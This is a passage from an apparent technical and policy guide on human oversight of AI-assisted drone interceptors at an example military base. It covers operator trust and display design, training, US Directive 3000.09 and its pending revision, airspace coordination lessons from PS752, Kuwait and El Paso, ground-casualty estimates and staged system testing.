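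Suppose operators misjudge 10% of tracks when they see no recommendation, 2% when they see a correct one and 40% when they see a wrong one. Recommendations then reduce mistakes only if fewer than 21% of them are wrong. During the raid, about 8% of the recommendations to fire are wrong, so operators who see them make about 5 mistakes per 100 flagged tracks instead of 10. On the quiet day, 91% are wrong, and operators make about 37 mistakes per 100.

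The same recommendation can therefore help during a raid and do a lot of harm on an ordinary day. With results like these, the base should hide the recommendation in quiet periods until the operator has looked at the evidence and entered a judgement. If the judgement and the recommendation disagree, the screen can prompt the operator to look again. During a raid, when there is less time and the recommendation is usually right, it can appear straight away.

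Too little trust is also dangerous. Hawley accepts that a mass missile attack can require a high level of automation, and warns that operators who restrict the system too much may be overwhelmed. If the base's operators reject most correct recommendations, the interceptors will provide little protection.

### What the display should show

Each part of the F/A-18 loss suggests a requirement for the operator's controls.

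| What happened with Patriot | Requirement at the example base |
|---|---|
| An order to prepare also released a shot | Separate controls for preparing the launcher and firing at a named track |
| The tactical director didn't know or remember the mode | The mode appears beside every launch control |
| A false track looked real | The screen shows which sensors detect the object, and when each last did |
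| The interceptor found a different aircraft | The interceptor breaks off if its camera doesn't find the assigned target |

The operator also needs to see what will happen if they do nothing. In veto mode, the screen might show "Launch at track 27 in 14 s unless stopped", and in approval mode, "No launch at track 27 unless approved within 14 s". With only a button and a countdown, the operator might not know whether pressing the button would stop the launch or approve it.

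The operator's screen should show evidence against an engagement as clearly as evidence for it. A screen that shows "drone, 92%" in large figures and hides "matches a scheduled flight" behind a tab encourages approval. The screen should also show the age and source of each piece of evidence, so that an operator doesn't count one camera image twice because two systems reported it.

When the software asks for approval also matters. If it asks as soon as it has a track, the operator may decide before the camera image and flight-plan check arrive, but if it waits for every item, there may be no time left to decide. The example base's software could ask once it has the track, camera image and flight-plan check, or when 12 s remain, whichever comes first, and mark anything missing as "not checked".

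If fewer than 12 s remain when a track first appears, the screen shouldn't present an ordinary approval button, because pressing it would record a considered decision that the operator had no time to make. The system should follow the rule the base agreed beforehand and show the operator what it is doing. Investigators could then see that the action followed from the rule, and wouldn't blame the operator.

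When an input is faulty, the display should show operators what they can no longer conclude from it. The Gettysburg's crew did not know that their IFF was failing, and a small red light labelled "receiver 2" might not have helped them much. The screen should show "Friendly aircraft may show as unknown" beside every affected track, so that operators know what the fault means for their next decision. The command system should also stop recommending shots that depend on the faulty input.

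However, each added warning draws attention from the others. Hawley points out that automation often gives operators less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to watch. If six components fail because one cable is loose, the operator needs one message about the consequence, while the maintenance crew can have all six fault messages. The base should test its messages by switching off inputs during an exercise and asking operators what they can still rely on. If they can't answer within a few seconds, the base should rewrite the message.

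### Training for rare events

The general who asked for the Patriot study described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to stay highly alert for long periods when nothing unusual happens. People who only watch a system also take longer to notice a problem and take over, and they gradually lose the skills to do so.

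The base can reduce this by having operators classify some ordinary traffic themselves on quiet shifts, before they see the software's answer, and then compare the two. This would keep them in practice and help them learn where the software is unreliable, such as with gulls at dusk. Short watches would also help, provided each handover includes the current faults, expected friendly flights and firing mode.

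Exercises should include wrong recommendations, missing data and friendly aircraft in unexpected places, without warning to the crew. If every exercise ends with a correct interception, operators learn that approval is always the right answer. In some exercises, the right decision should therefore be to hold fire, and in others the crew should have to approve quickly despite incomplete information.

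Operators can practise handling surprises more safely on a separate simulator with the same screens and controls, even though it can't fully reproduce the pressure of a real attack. Adding surprises to the live air picture during a normal shift would be more realistic, but it is too dangerous unless the crew has physically disconnected the launchers, because a test command could reach a live launch station. Disconnecting the launchers leaves the base undefended, and operators who know about it may not take the exercise seriously.

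The trainers should also record how often each crew approves a wrong shot, rejects a right one and runs out of time, because a single pass mark hides these differences. If a crew makes no errors in 30 test cases, the earlier formula for trials without a failure supports only the claim that its error rate is below about 10%. A one-day certification is therefore not enough, and the base needs a library of cases and several months of practice.

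Experience matters as much as course length. Hawley found that normal Army postings moved people out of hands-on Patriot roles before they became proficient. The example base could keep its operators in post for longer and put at least one experienced person on every shift. This would be expensive for a small base, but Hawley argues that a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

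### Directive 3000.09

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security notes that this phrase has no agreed definition, and that a 2016 US statement called it deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation. An older requirement for "positive human control" of air defences had the same problem. In Hawley's experience, officials could regard it as met as long as someone was sitting at the console.

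The directive requires three senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development, and again before the military starts using them. It does not ban any type of weapon, as Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities, said at its release. He also called the new version "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

If the example base were American, the need for this senior review would depend on how it intended to use its interceptors.

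| Intended use | Class in the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| An operator selects every target, and the system has no autonomous mode | Semi-autonomous | Not required |
| Veto mode, only against sudden or mass attacks on the base | Operator-supervised autonomous | Not required if the targets are equipment, such as drones |
| Veto mode for everyday use | Operator-supervised autonomous | Probably required |
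| The system selects and attacks targets, and nobody can stop it | Autonomous | Required |

The exemption in the second row covers "time-critical or saturation attacks" on fixed sites with people on them. It applies even if the weapon is at another location and connected by a network. Without the exemption, a base that used veto mode during a raid would need the same approval as an autonomous weapon designed to search for targets abroad.

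Under the directive, a switchable interceptor counts as autonomous even if its owners normally use approval mode, because one of its intended modes is autonomous. Locking the example base's interceptor in approval mode, as suggested earlier to avoid extra software checks, would therefore also simplify its legal position.

The exemption is reasonable in principle because these attacks overwhelm an approval system, but they are also the attacks in which supervision is weakest. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed so that operators can intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". At the example base, the interceptor leaves 67.5 s after detection and the last useful abort is at 75 s, so an operator has at most 7.5 s to notice a mistake in flight and press abort. If six interceptors leave together, the operator has an average of 1.25 s for each. The abort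 button might meet the directive's definition while giving the operator no practical control.

The base should therefore prove that supervision works before it relies on the exemption. Testers could run mock raids in which one of six tracks is a friendly aircraft, and count how often operators stop the engagement of that aircraft in time. If operators usually fail, the base could add more of them, limit how many interceptors launch at once, or require approval for any track that shows signs of being a crewed aircraft. The directive sets no pass mark for such a test, so the base would have to choose one.

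The exemption covers only the senior review. The military service that owns the interceptor must still document why the exemption applies, test the system realistically, carry out a legal review and certify that operators have the necessary training. The display must clearly show which actions the operator takes and which the system takes. That rule would have helped crews in 2003, because the operator made a launcher ready and the system then fired it.

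The directive also applies to the group approval of six drones. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage a "specific target group" selected by an operator, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but a general type of target doesn't count as one. An operator could therefore select six listed tracks, but an order to attack every Shahed-type drone for the next hour would make the system autonomous. Just Security raises a harder case, in which an operator selects a tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then search for the separate tanks. The example base avoids this question by ending the authorisation when a drone leaves the group.

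The directive's definition of failure, under which reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets", supports treating a missed attack as a hazard. The commander therefore has to decide what is acceptable, using the ranking of losses agreed with the airport.

### The overdue revision

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. No revised version appears to have been published by early December, so a base that is planning now has to work from the 2023 text and expect it to change.

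The memorandum gives only a general idea of what the revision might contain. It calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also requires AI to be reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". For an interceptor, that definition needs a time limit, because an abort command is useless if it arrives after a 12.5 s flight has ended.

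Congress may add rules of its own. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported on one such attempt.

Officials also face pressure to act faster against drones. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon told officials in a 5 November memo to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction".

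The memo seems to concern approvals for buying and using equipment, not decisions about single tracks. Even so, a commander who must report every refusal but not every hasty approval has an incentive to approve. The example base should record both refusals and hasty approvals, including near misses in which an operator stopped a wrong shot.

### Whether the rules should cover command software

The main dispute over the revision is which parts of a system count as the weapon. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that people still apply the directive mainly to the drone or missile, although software elsewhere increasingly combines the sensor data, selects the target and decides when to strike. They want the definition to cover any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs in a munition or in the system that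 commands one.

The interceptor at the example base attacks only the track it receives. Reviewers who assess only the interceptor may regard it as a guided weapon under an operator's command, even when the command system chose the track and no operator took part. An update to the ranking software could then change which aircraft the base fires at without any change to the interceptor.

The 2023 directive may already cover this case, because a weapon is no longer semi-autonomous once software selects the target instead of the operator. But the directive excludes "systems that are not weapon systems" and relies on another Pentagon document to define "weapon system". A command system bought separately, from a different company, could therefore be excluded.

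Just Security argues for a narrower revision that clarifies the directive's definitions without overhauling it, partly because the same machine can belong to different classes depending on how a military uses it. Its example is Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, although its operators made the final decision to attack. Just Security also wants the Pentagon to clarify how the rules apply to AI that plans or advises elsewhere in an engagement, so it doesn't oppose covering command software.

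Requiring three senior officials to approve every substantial change to too many programs would delay safety fixes to the bases that need them. At Dhahran, the corrected Patriot software arrived a day too late even without such a review. CSIS would include any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". Read broadly, this could take in tracking software and even the program that looks up flight plans. Bondar and Mande don't intend to cause such delays, since they want the US military to start experimenting with autonomy now.

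A workable boundary would be drawn around any software that can cause a launch at a track no operator has selected. At the example base, this would include the ranking and release functions in veto mode but not the flight-plan program, which the hazard analysis covers anyway. It would also include a command system that sends targets to interceptors from several makers, even if none of the interceptors selects a target itself.

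Extending the definition would still not guarantee a senior review of the example base's system. A supervised system that defends a fixed site against sudden or mass attack would remain exempt, whether the target-selection software runs in the interceptor or the control room. The base will have to set its own test for effective supervision unless the revision includes one.

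## Protecting other aircraft and people on the ground

Once an interceptor is in flight, the operator at the example base has at most 7.5 s to stop it from hitting the wrong aircraft. The base can make such emergencies rarer by keeping other aircraft and people away from engagements, but it has to do most of that work before a drone appears.

### What still works within seconds

An airliner on final approach flies at about 70 m/s, so it needs 143 s to reach the runway from 10 km out. A drone flying at 180 km/h reaches the base's 1 km line 80 s after detection. If the airport closes its airspace only when the radar detects the drone, an airliner 10 km out at that moment will still be in the air when the interceptor arrives.

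| Measure | What the base needs beforehand | What it can still do within seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Closed or restricted airspace | A published notice, and time for aircraft to leave | Very little |
| Safe corridors | Agreed routes and heights for friendly and civil aircraft | Software can compare a track with the corridor at once |
| No-fire volumes | A checked map in the command system and the interceptor's monitor | Block a launch or turn an interceptor away |
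| Live data from air traffic control | A tested link and correct translation | Show known flights on the operator's screen |
| A person who can halt flights and firing | Authority from both the base and the airport | Stop new launches, and hold aircraft that are still on the ground |

Restricting the airspace in advance also makes identification easier, because fewer harmless aircraft are around. But an unknown track inside the restricted area isn't necessarily hostile, since lost pilots and air ambulances may enter it. Similarly, an aircraft that follows a corridor is probably friendly, but an emergency may force a friendly aircraft to leave it.

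A no-fire volume is a block of airspace in which the base may not engage anything. Some are fixed, such as the airport's approach path, and others move with an aircraft. During an interceptor's 12.5 s flight, the airliner covers 875 m. The interceptor also needs 230 m to turn away, so a moving volume should reach at least 1.1 km ahead of the airliner. That volume takes 16 s to pass any given point, so with a landing every two minutes, the base would be unable to intercept a drone there about 13% of the time. Stopping the landings during a raid would be better than shrinking the volume.

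Live data replaces the 15 s phone call to air traffic control. If the civil radar updates every 5 s, an airliner moves 350 m between updates. The data also covers only the flights that controllers know about, which excludes most hobby drones.

An airspace coordinator with a hold-fire button and a direct line to the control tower could have authority over both flights and firing. A hold-fire order reaches the launcher within 3 s, but telling a pilot to break off a landing takes much longer and leaves the aircraft in the air. If an airliner is at risk, the coordinator should therefore stop the firing first. The base also needs a rule for what to do when the coordinator doesn't answer.

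### Flight PS752

On 8 January 2020, Iran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. About four hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at bases in Iraq that US forces used. It expected a counterstrike and had put its air defences on high alert.

Iran's final report on the downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 attributes it to a mobile missile unit whose direction readings were off by 105 degrees. An earlier Iranian report gave the error as 107 degrees (AIN, 2020). At a range of 5 km, a 105-degree error misplaces an aircraft by almost 8 km. According to the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), the airliner would have seemed to approach from the southwest, the direction of Iraq, when it was coming from the airport to the southeast.

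The operator needed permission to fire. According to Iran, communication with his command failed and he fired without permission. The Canadian team found no evidence of jamming and thought the facts were more consistent with an overload, either of the link or of the people at the other end.

Canada's Transportation Safety Board considered the misalignment plausible but noted that Iran gave no evidence for it and did not explain how it happened (Fox and Van Themsche, 2021, *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752*). Iran's investigators had treated military activities as outside their scope. Neither government was neutral, since Canada had lost 55 citizens and was seeking reparations, while Iran was investigating its own armed forces.

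Nine other flights had left the airport that day, four of them after the time Iran says the unit moved. The Government of Canada team concluded that the unit's command very likely missed many chances to notice that departing airliners appeared in the wrong place. Iran says the unit was on standby until five minutes before PS752 took off, which would have given it little chance to notice the error. The Canadian team thought it unlikely that the unit would have been on standby during a high alert.

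The example base could guard against this with a simple check. Its command system can compare each airliner's position on its own radar with the position from the civil radar, and block launches if the two bearings differ by more than one degree. The check would reveal an error of 105 degrees as soon as one airliner took off.

Iran rated the risk of misidentifying an airliner as low and kept the airspace over Tehran open. The only safeguard that applied to PS752 was that the military had to approve each departure, and AIN reports that it had approved this one. Iran did not publish notices about traffic to Iraq and routes in the west of the country until more than three hours after PS752 took off.

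The military also had the information it needed to recognise the airliner. According to *Command and Control Failures*, part of the Canadian analysis, Iran's civil-military coordination centre had access to civil radar data and flight information for PS752. Iran has not explained how the missile unit was connected to that centre.

Takeoff clearance protects an airliner only if it also restricts the weapons. At the example base, clearing a departure should automatically create a no-fire volume that moves with the flight, and the aircraft should wait until the command system confirms that the volume is active. The base could also block veto mode until the tower reports that departures have stopped and every airliner on approach has landed or left. If the operator loses contact with the coordinator, approval mode should remain in force, and the base should not fire at anything that could be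 a civil flight.

### The F-15Es lost over Kuwait

The United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, the third day of its war with Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM, the US command for the region, blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" in the first official statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). It also mentioned attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, but did not specify whether the missiles that hit the F-15Es came from the ground or the air.

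People familiar with the incident suspected that at least one Kuwaiti fighter shot down the US F-15s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. They said that fire from the ground was no longer the leading theory, although some early commentary had suspected a Patriot battery. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that a single fighter may have launched three missiles while responding to Iranian drones.

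It is unclear whether the F-15Es' IFF was working. A former fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a missing transponder reply would not have justified an attack, because the pilot should then have tried to identify the aircraft by eye. Kuwaiti forces were under pressure because an Iranian drone attack had killed six US soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before.

The cause still appears to be officially unexplained. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) stated in September that public information had not clarified why the aircraft were misidentified. An October update of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists the three jets as losses to friendly fire but gives no findings on the cause.

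A similar accident may have happened on 4 December, also after drone and missile threats. CENTCOM's preliminary assessment is that an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). The full investigation is still under way.

New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait* (2026) links the F-15E losses to worries about AI weapons but offers no evidence that AI played a part. No AI-driven interceptor is known to have been involved in the Kuwait losses, the PS752 disaster or the laser incident near El Paso. These cases are useful as evidence about coordination, which an AI interceptor needs as much as any other weapon does.

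If a fighter did shoot down the F-15Es, stricter rules for ground launchers would not have prevented it. The example base's coordinator should therefore be able to contact everyone who may fire nearby, including fighter pilots and neighbouring units. They all need the same list of friendly flights, because a pilot sent to chase drones may otherwise treat every fast track as a drone.

### El Paso and the agreements that followed

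In early February 2026, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) fired a laser borrowed from the Pentagon at an object near Fort Bliss, an Army base beside El Paso, Texas. CBP believed the object was a drug cartel's drone, but it now appears to have been a party balloon (NPR, 2026). The Associated Press's *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) instead reports that the laser did not hit a target.

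The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland*, an opinion piece, says that CBP had not coordinated with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. On the night of 10 February, the FAA ordered a ten-day closure of the airspace within 11 miles of El Paso's airport, but lifted it within hours. ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute* (2026) attributes the closure to a clash between agencies over the laser. The FAA and the Pentagon had already planned a meeting about the laser's safety for 20 February, and ASIS International notes that the closure would have ended the day after that meeting.

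Two weeks later, members of Congress said that the military had used a laser to shoot down one of CBP's own drones. The FAA responded by closing more airspace, the Associated Press reports. The military must formally notify the FAA whenever it acts against a drone in US airspace, but a notification sent after the shot does not protect aircraft that were nearby. In June, a congressman was still asking for an official report on the El Paso closure (Lopez, 2026, *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report*).

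US Customs and Border Protection could fire the weapon and the Federal Aviation Administration could close the airspace, but apparently nobody was coordinating the two agencies. A base with a coordinator would have settled the conditions for firing before the weapon arrived.

The agencies have since moved in that direction, testing a laser at White Sands in New Mexico in March and announcing a safety agreement on 10 April. FAA (2026) concluded that, with proper controls in place, the lasers "do not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft". The FAA's administrator made the stronger claim that they present no "increased risk" to the flying public (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser*, 2026).

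The April agreement allows advance approval for use under defined conditions, which should reduce the need for emergency closures, according to Small Wars Journal's *Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace* (2026). Advance approval suits short engagements because the regulator decides long before the drone arrives, and software can check the conditions just before firing. The laser's maker says it shuts off automatically if it fails a pre-fire checklist (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon and FAA have successful counterdrone laser trial run* (2026)). The example base could give its launcher a similar checklist, covering radar alignment, live civil data and the distance to the nearest airliner.

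The FAA's conclusion about lasers doesn't apply to interceptors. An operator can switch off a laser at once, but an interceptor keeps flying after launch and has to come down somewhere.

On 9 November 2026, five US departments announced a broader agreement on evaluating and using counter-drone systems. They are Defense, Transportation, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice. Vincent (2026), in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*, describes the process:

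- The departments work with the FAA and the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates radio, as they develop and integrate new systems.
- The FAA quickly reviews each proposed system and assesses its safety risks, including the arrangements for keeping it apart from other aircraft.
- The FAA supplies data on any unsafe conditions and recommends ways to reduce the risk.
- If the FAA still thinks the protection is inadequate, it can take its own measures, including restricting airspace.

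Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (2026) quotes the FAA's administrator as saying this creates a "consistent process". That would be a clear improvement on El Paso, where the FAA's safety meeting came too late. But the departments did not publish the text, so it is unclear how long a review may take or what happens if the FAA and the Pentagon disagree. The only enforcement power that officials described is restricting airspace, which protects aircraft but leaves the airport to suffer the consequences of a disagreement.

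Coordination may also become more necessary because a Pentagon policy quoted in The Cipher Brief lets commanders act against drones beyond an installation's fence. Intercepting a drone there keeps debris off the base, but the interception happens above land and traffic that the base doesn't control.

### Guidance for European airports

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has issued guidance to European airports on managing drone incidents. Zieliński (2026), in *AI-enabled defense-in-depth*, summarises the steps as report, assess, decide, respond and recover. The guidance covers how aerodromes and air traffic services respond and doesn't favour any particular technology. An airport can therefore fit an interceptor into this procedure, but the guidance offers little help with deciding whether the interceptor's AI is safe.

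The EASA steps suit a small drone that lingers near a runway better than an attack. When drone reports grounded over 1,000 flights at London's Gatwick airport in 2018, staff had time to talk to one another. At the example base, 39.5 s is too short for separate teams to report, assess and decide in turn. The airport and the base should agree on those decisions beforehand and use the steps mainly for slower incidents and for the period after an interception.

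After an interceptor launch, staff have to find both the target and the interceptor, or establish that neither is on the runway, before flights resume. They should also keep people away from the wreckage until specialists have checked it for explosives.

Zieliński proposes adding AI to score the risk of each incident. People would make the decisions, and staff would update the software and procedures afterwards. The proposal is based on a scenario exercise and a comparison with existing guidance, so its performance at a working airport is unknown.

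### Estimating casualties on the ground

An interceptor can hurt people even if every aircraft stays clear. A simple estimate is:

Expected casualties per launch = chance of an uncontrolled fall × harmful area × people outdoors per unit area

The harmful area is the ground on which the falling interceptor would injure or kill anyone standing there. Suppose 1 launch in 20 ends in an uncontrolled fall, the harmful area is 10 m² (0.00001 km²) and there are 2,000 people per km² outdoors:

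0.05 × 0.00001 × 2,000 = 0.001

That is one casualty per 1,000 launches on average, or one every 25 years if the base launches 40 interceptors a year. The result depends heavily on where the interceptor falls.

| Assumption changed | Expected casualties per launch |
|---|---|
| None | 0.001 |
| 1 launch in 100 ends in an uncontrolled fall | 0.0002 |
| Falls on a car park with 200 people on 5,000 m² | 0.02 |
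| Falls on farmland with 20 people per km² | 0.00001 |

If an interceptor spends 10% of its flight over the car park and the rest over farmland, and is equally likely to fall at any point, the estimate is 0.002, almost all of it from the car park. Moving the launcher so that the route avoids the car park would cut the risk by a factor of about 200, far more than the base could expect from a more reliable interceptor.

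The estimate so far leaves out the target, which normally falls when an interception succeeds. If that happens in 70% of launches and the target's harmful area is 30 m², the target adds 0.042 expected casualties per launch at the original density, 42 times the interceptor's contribution.

The wreckage also keeps moving forward as it falls. Without air resistance, an object takes about 6.4 s to fall 200 m. In that time, a drone that was flying at 50 m/s would travel 320 m, and one that was flying at 150 m/s would travel 960 m and land almost on the base. A damaged drone that can still glide may go further. The area that needs to be empty is therefore mostly between the interception point and the base. If the target's explosive survives and goes off on the ground, it could harm an area 100 times larger than the falling wreckage would. Such explosions would then add as much risk as the wreckage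 even if they happened in only 1 interception in 100.

Sirens can reduce these figures within seconds. For the 180 km/h drone, people have 73 s to take cover between the first reliable track and the interception. If half of them get under a roof strong enough to stop the debris, the expected casualties halve.

The base has to compare this risk with the harm from holding fire. Suppose each attack that gets through causes one casualty on average, and the objects being fired at certainly have nobody on board. During the raid, when 92% of alarms are real, each launch prevents about 0.64 casualties and causes 0.043. On the quiet day, when 9% of alarms are real, each launch prevents 0.063 and causes 0.043. The case for firing over a populated area on the quiet day is therefore weak unless the operator has better evidence than the alarm.

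A 1-in-150,000 chance of destroying an airliner with 150 people on board adds another 0.001 expected deaths per launch. Showing that the chance is that low would take 450,000 launches without a failure, so the base has to keep airliners out of the interceptor's reach rather than rely on testing.

### Nets, collisions and explosives

| | Net capture | Collision | Explosive interceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
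| What comes down after a success | The target, under tow or a parachute | The target and often the interceptor, in large pieces | Fragments of both, over a wider area |
| What happens after a miss | The interceptor can usually fly back | It may be able to fly back | An armed interceptor has to land or destroy itself |
| Main danger on the ground | The interceptor drops the target on the way back | The wreckage falls in an unpredictable place | Fragments or an unexploded interceptor hit people |

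Net capture is usually the safest method for people on the ground because the interceptor can carry the target to an empty place. The target's explosive may remain intact, though, so the interceptor should avoid carrying it over buildings. If a drone is too fast to catch with a net, the base may have to choose between ramming it, using an explosive against it and taking shelter.

The 1-in-20 figure is an assumption. One of the Israeli interceptors ordered to self-destruct in 2018 reportedly landed in Syria instead, and the target in the Latvian trial glided on after its interception. Such incidents are a poor basis for estimating how often uncontrolled falls happen, because the total number of comparable launches is unknown. The base should ask each manufacturer for records of every launch, including failed tests, that show where each interceptor and target came down. Sixty launches in realistic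 conditions without an uncontrolled fall would support a rate below 1 in 20.

The choice of interceptor can also vary around the perimeter. The example base might use net interceptors on the side facing the town, allow collisions only over the farmland, and accept explosive interceptors only if it can keep the ground below them empty.

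## Testing the whole system, approving it and managing changes

The example base has now set limits for the interceptor, trained its operators and agreed rules with the airport. Its engineers have tested most of these measures separately, but separate tests missed the lost abort order. They therefore need to test the whole system before anyone approves it, and repeat some of those tests whenever something changes.

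### Five stages of testing

It makes sense to start with cheap and harmless tests, and to launch live interceptors only after the system has passed them.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What counts as failure | Where to go back to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Conflicting time limits, missing commands | An interceptor keeps heading for a protected aircraft after an abort | The requirements |
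| Real hardware, simulated targets | True delays, misread messages, faults after a restart | An abort takes more than 3 s, or a launch order has no matching authorisation | Simulation, using the measured delays |
| Silent running, with launch disabled | False alarms from local traffic, birds and weather | The system recommends engaging a known civil flight | Image tests or interface checks, depending on the cause |
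| Live interceptions | Steering errors, failed launches, where wreckage falls | The interceptor crosses a boundary, ignores an abort or lands outside the cleared area | Hardware tests |
| Mass attacks with added faults | Overload, confusing displays, safeguards that fail together | The system engages a friendly aircraft, or the crew relies on a faulty input | Hardware tests or operator training |

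A simulator can run thousands of approaches overnight, but it reproduces the lost abort only if it delays messages as the real network does. If it delivers every order instantly, no order is more than two seconds old and every abort works. Engineers can start with the longest delay that each product's specification allows, then replace it with the delays measured in the hardware stage.

In the hardware stage, testers connect the real command system, network and launcher to an inert interceptor and feed in simulated tracks. They load the network with traffic, restart each part during a simulated engagement and compare the logs at both ends. These tests would probably have exposed the abort problem within a day.

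During silent running, the system tracks real traffic and makes recommendations, but the crew has physically disconnected the launchers. Suppose the base's radar tracks 100 harmless objects a day. If the software wrongly flags 1% of them, as it did in earlier tests, 60 days will produce about 60 false alarms. If there are 180, the false alarm rate at this base is three times the rate in those tests. Running for 60 days without a restart would also reveal a slow clock drift like the one at Dhahran.

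Silent running has some large gaps. Real attackers seldom appear, so the base has to fly its own test drones. An air ambulance that visits twice a month will appear only about four times in 60 days, so the base should ask its crew to fly extra approaches. A trial in June provides no evidence about how the system performs in November fog. The software may behave differently when it detects no launcher, so engineers should connect a dummy launcher that reports "ready" but can't fire.

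Live interceptions should take place at a test range, over empty ground. The trials can continue after a miss, which counts against the hit rate, but they should stop immediately if an interceptor ignores an abort command. The range has its own radar and network, so engineers should bring the base's command software and reproduce the delays they measured at the base. To test how the system responds when a target's identity changes, they can fly a target drone that switches on a friendly transponder halfway through its approach.

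For the mass attacks, suppose the engineers have eight faults to introduce, such as a dead radio link or a misaligned radar. Testing all 8 single faults and 28 pairs with three sizes of raid takes 108 raids, which would need 27 days of flying at four raids a day, or 18 hours on the test bench at ten minutes each. Engineers can therefore run all 108 on the bench and fly only the worst ones. If they add simulated drones to the real ones, they must keep the simulated tracks away from any launcher that can fire. An interceptor fired at a track with no real target may home in on a real aircraft, as one did in 2003.

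After a failure, engineers should go back to the earliest test stage that could have revealed it. Suppose an abort takes 3.4 s in a live trial, but the slowest abort in bench tests took 2.8 s. The bench traffic was probably too light, so they should make it heavier and reproduce the slow abort on the bench before fixing it. If they just adjust the interceptor at the range and fly again, bench tests will not reveal the next fault of the same kind.

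### US test guidelines and published trials

On 10 March 2026, Joint Interagency Task Force 401 issued common guidelines for testing counter-drone equipment. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon counter-drone task force issues guidance on testing, federal surveillance laws* (2026), the guidelines set baseline criteria for repeatable tests. The task force wanted to avoid duplicate tests and stop results from ending up in "disparate silos of unknown provenance and inconsistent quality". It first released a summary and later published the full unclassified version, as the Department of War's *JIATF 401 Publishes Testing and Evaluation Criteria* announced.

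The Army first applied the guidelines in May at Project Flytrap 5.0, an exercise in Lithuania with more than 20 systems. *Joint interagency task force enables standardized counter-UAS assessment* (Scher, 2026) describes a team that recorded performance with instruments while soldiers gave their opinions. The exercise also tested a common command interface. Scher gives no hit rates, false-alarm rates or delays, so a base can't use the account to judge a product.

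An Army research centre held another event, Warden, in Virginia the same month. Feeney (2026) reports in *Army-industry collaboration advances counter-UAS technology* that 17 companies tried lasers, jammers and an interceptor drone against more than a dozen types of drone, including a swarm. The companies submitted their own data, and the centre compared it with the drones' actual flight paths. The example base could do the same with each company's logs to check how accurately its system located the drones.

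Warden was a development event rather than an acceptance test. The centre's director said, "There are no failures for our industry partners". That attitude encourages companies to bring unfinished products and learn from their mistakes, but a base deciding whether to accept a system needs a pass mark set in advance.

Most published figures from integration trials come from manufacturers. Unmanned Airspace's *Fortem completes autonomous drone swarm intercept* reports a test in which five DroneHunters caught five drones flying pre-programmed attacks. A single SkyDome system planned and coordinated the interceptions without human involvement. The test is an impressive demonstration of coordination, but even if the five successes were independent, they would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 45%. Because no operator took part, the test also provides no evidence that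 an operator could stop a wrong capture.

A demonstration at Fort Hood, Texas, connected a radar, a weapon station and AI targeting software to a secure Army network. Unmanned Airspace's *Echodyne, Moog announce results of C-UAS testing in Fort Hood trial* gives an engagement time of less than three seconds. A buyer should ask what happened before those three seconds, since tracking and classification alone take 17 seconds at the example base.

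Other trials kept a person in control. US Africa Command tested a system in which cameras and sensors alert an operator, who launches a group of defending drones. DVIDS's *AFRICOM advances drone swarm defense system in second field test* reports that the system responded faster in the spring than in a February test. The US Army also tested an interceptor called IonStrike in Europe in February and asked users how well it worked with existing fire-control systems.

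Europe also has a standard test method. EVS's *Unmanned aircraft systems* (2024) covers detecting, tracking and identifying drones in set scenarios, including airport security. *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-drone Systems* (De Cubber, Doroftei and colleagues, 2025) also presents standard methods and performance measures. A site that uses the European method would still need separate tests for launches, aborts and falling debris.

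### Who accepts the remaining risk

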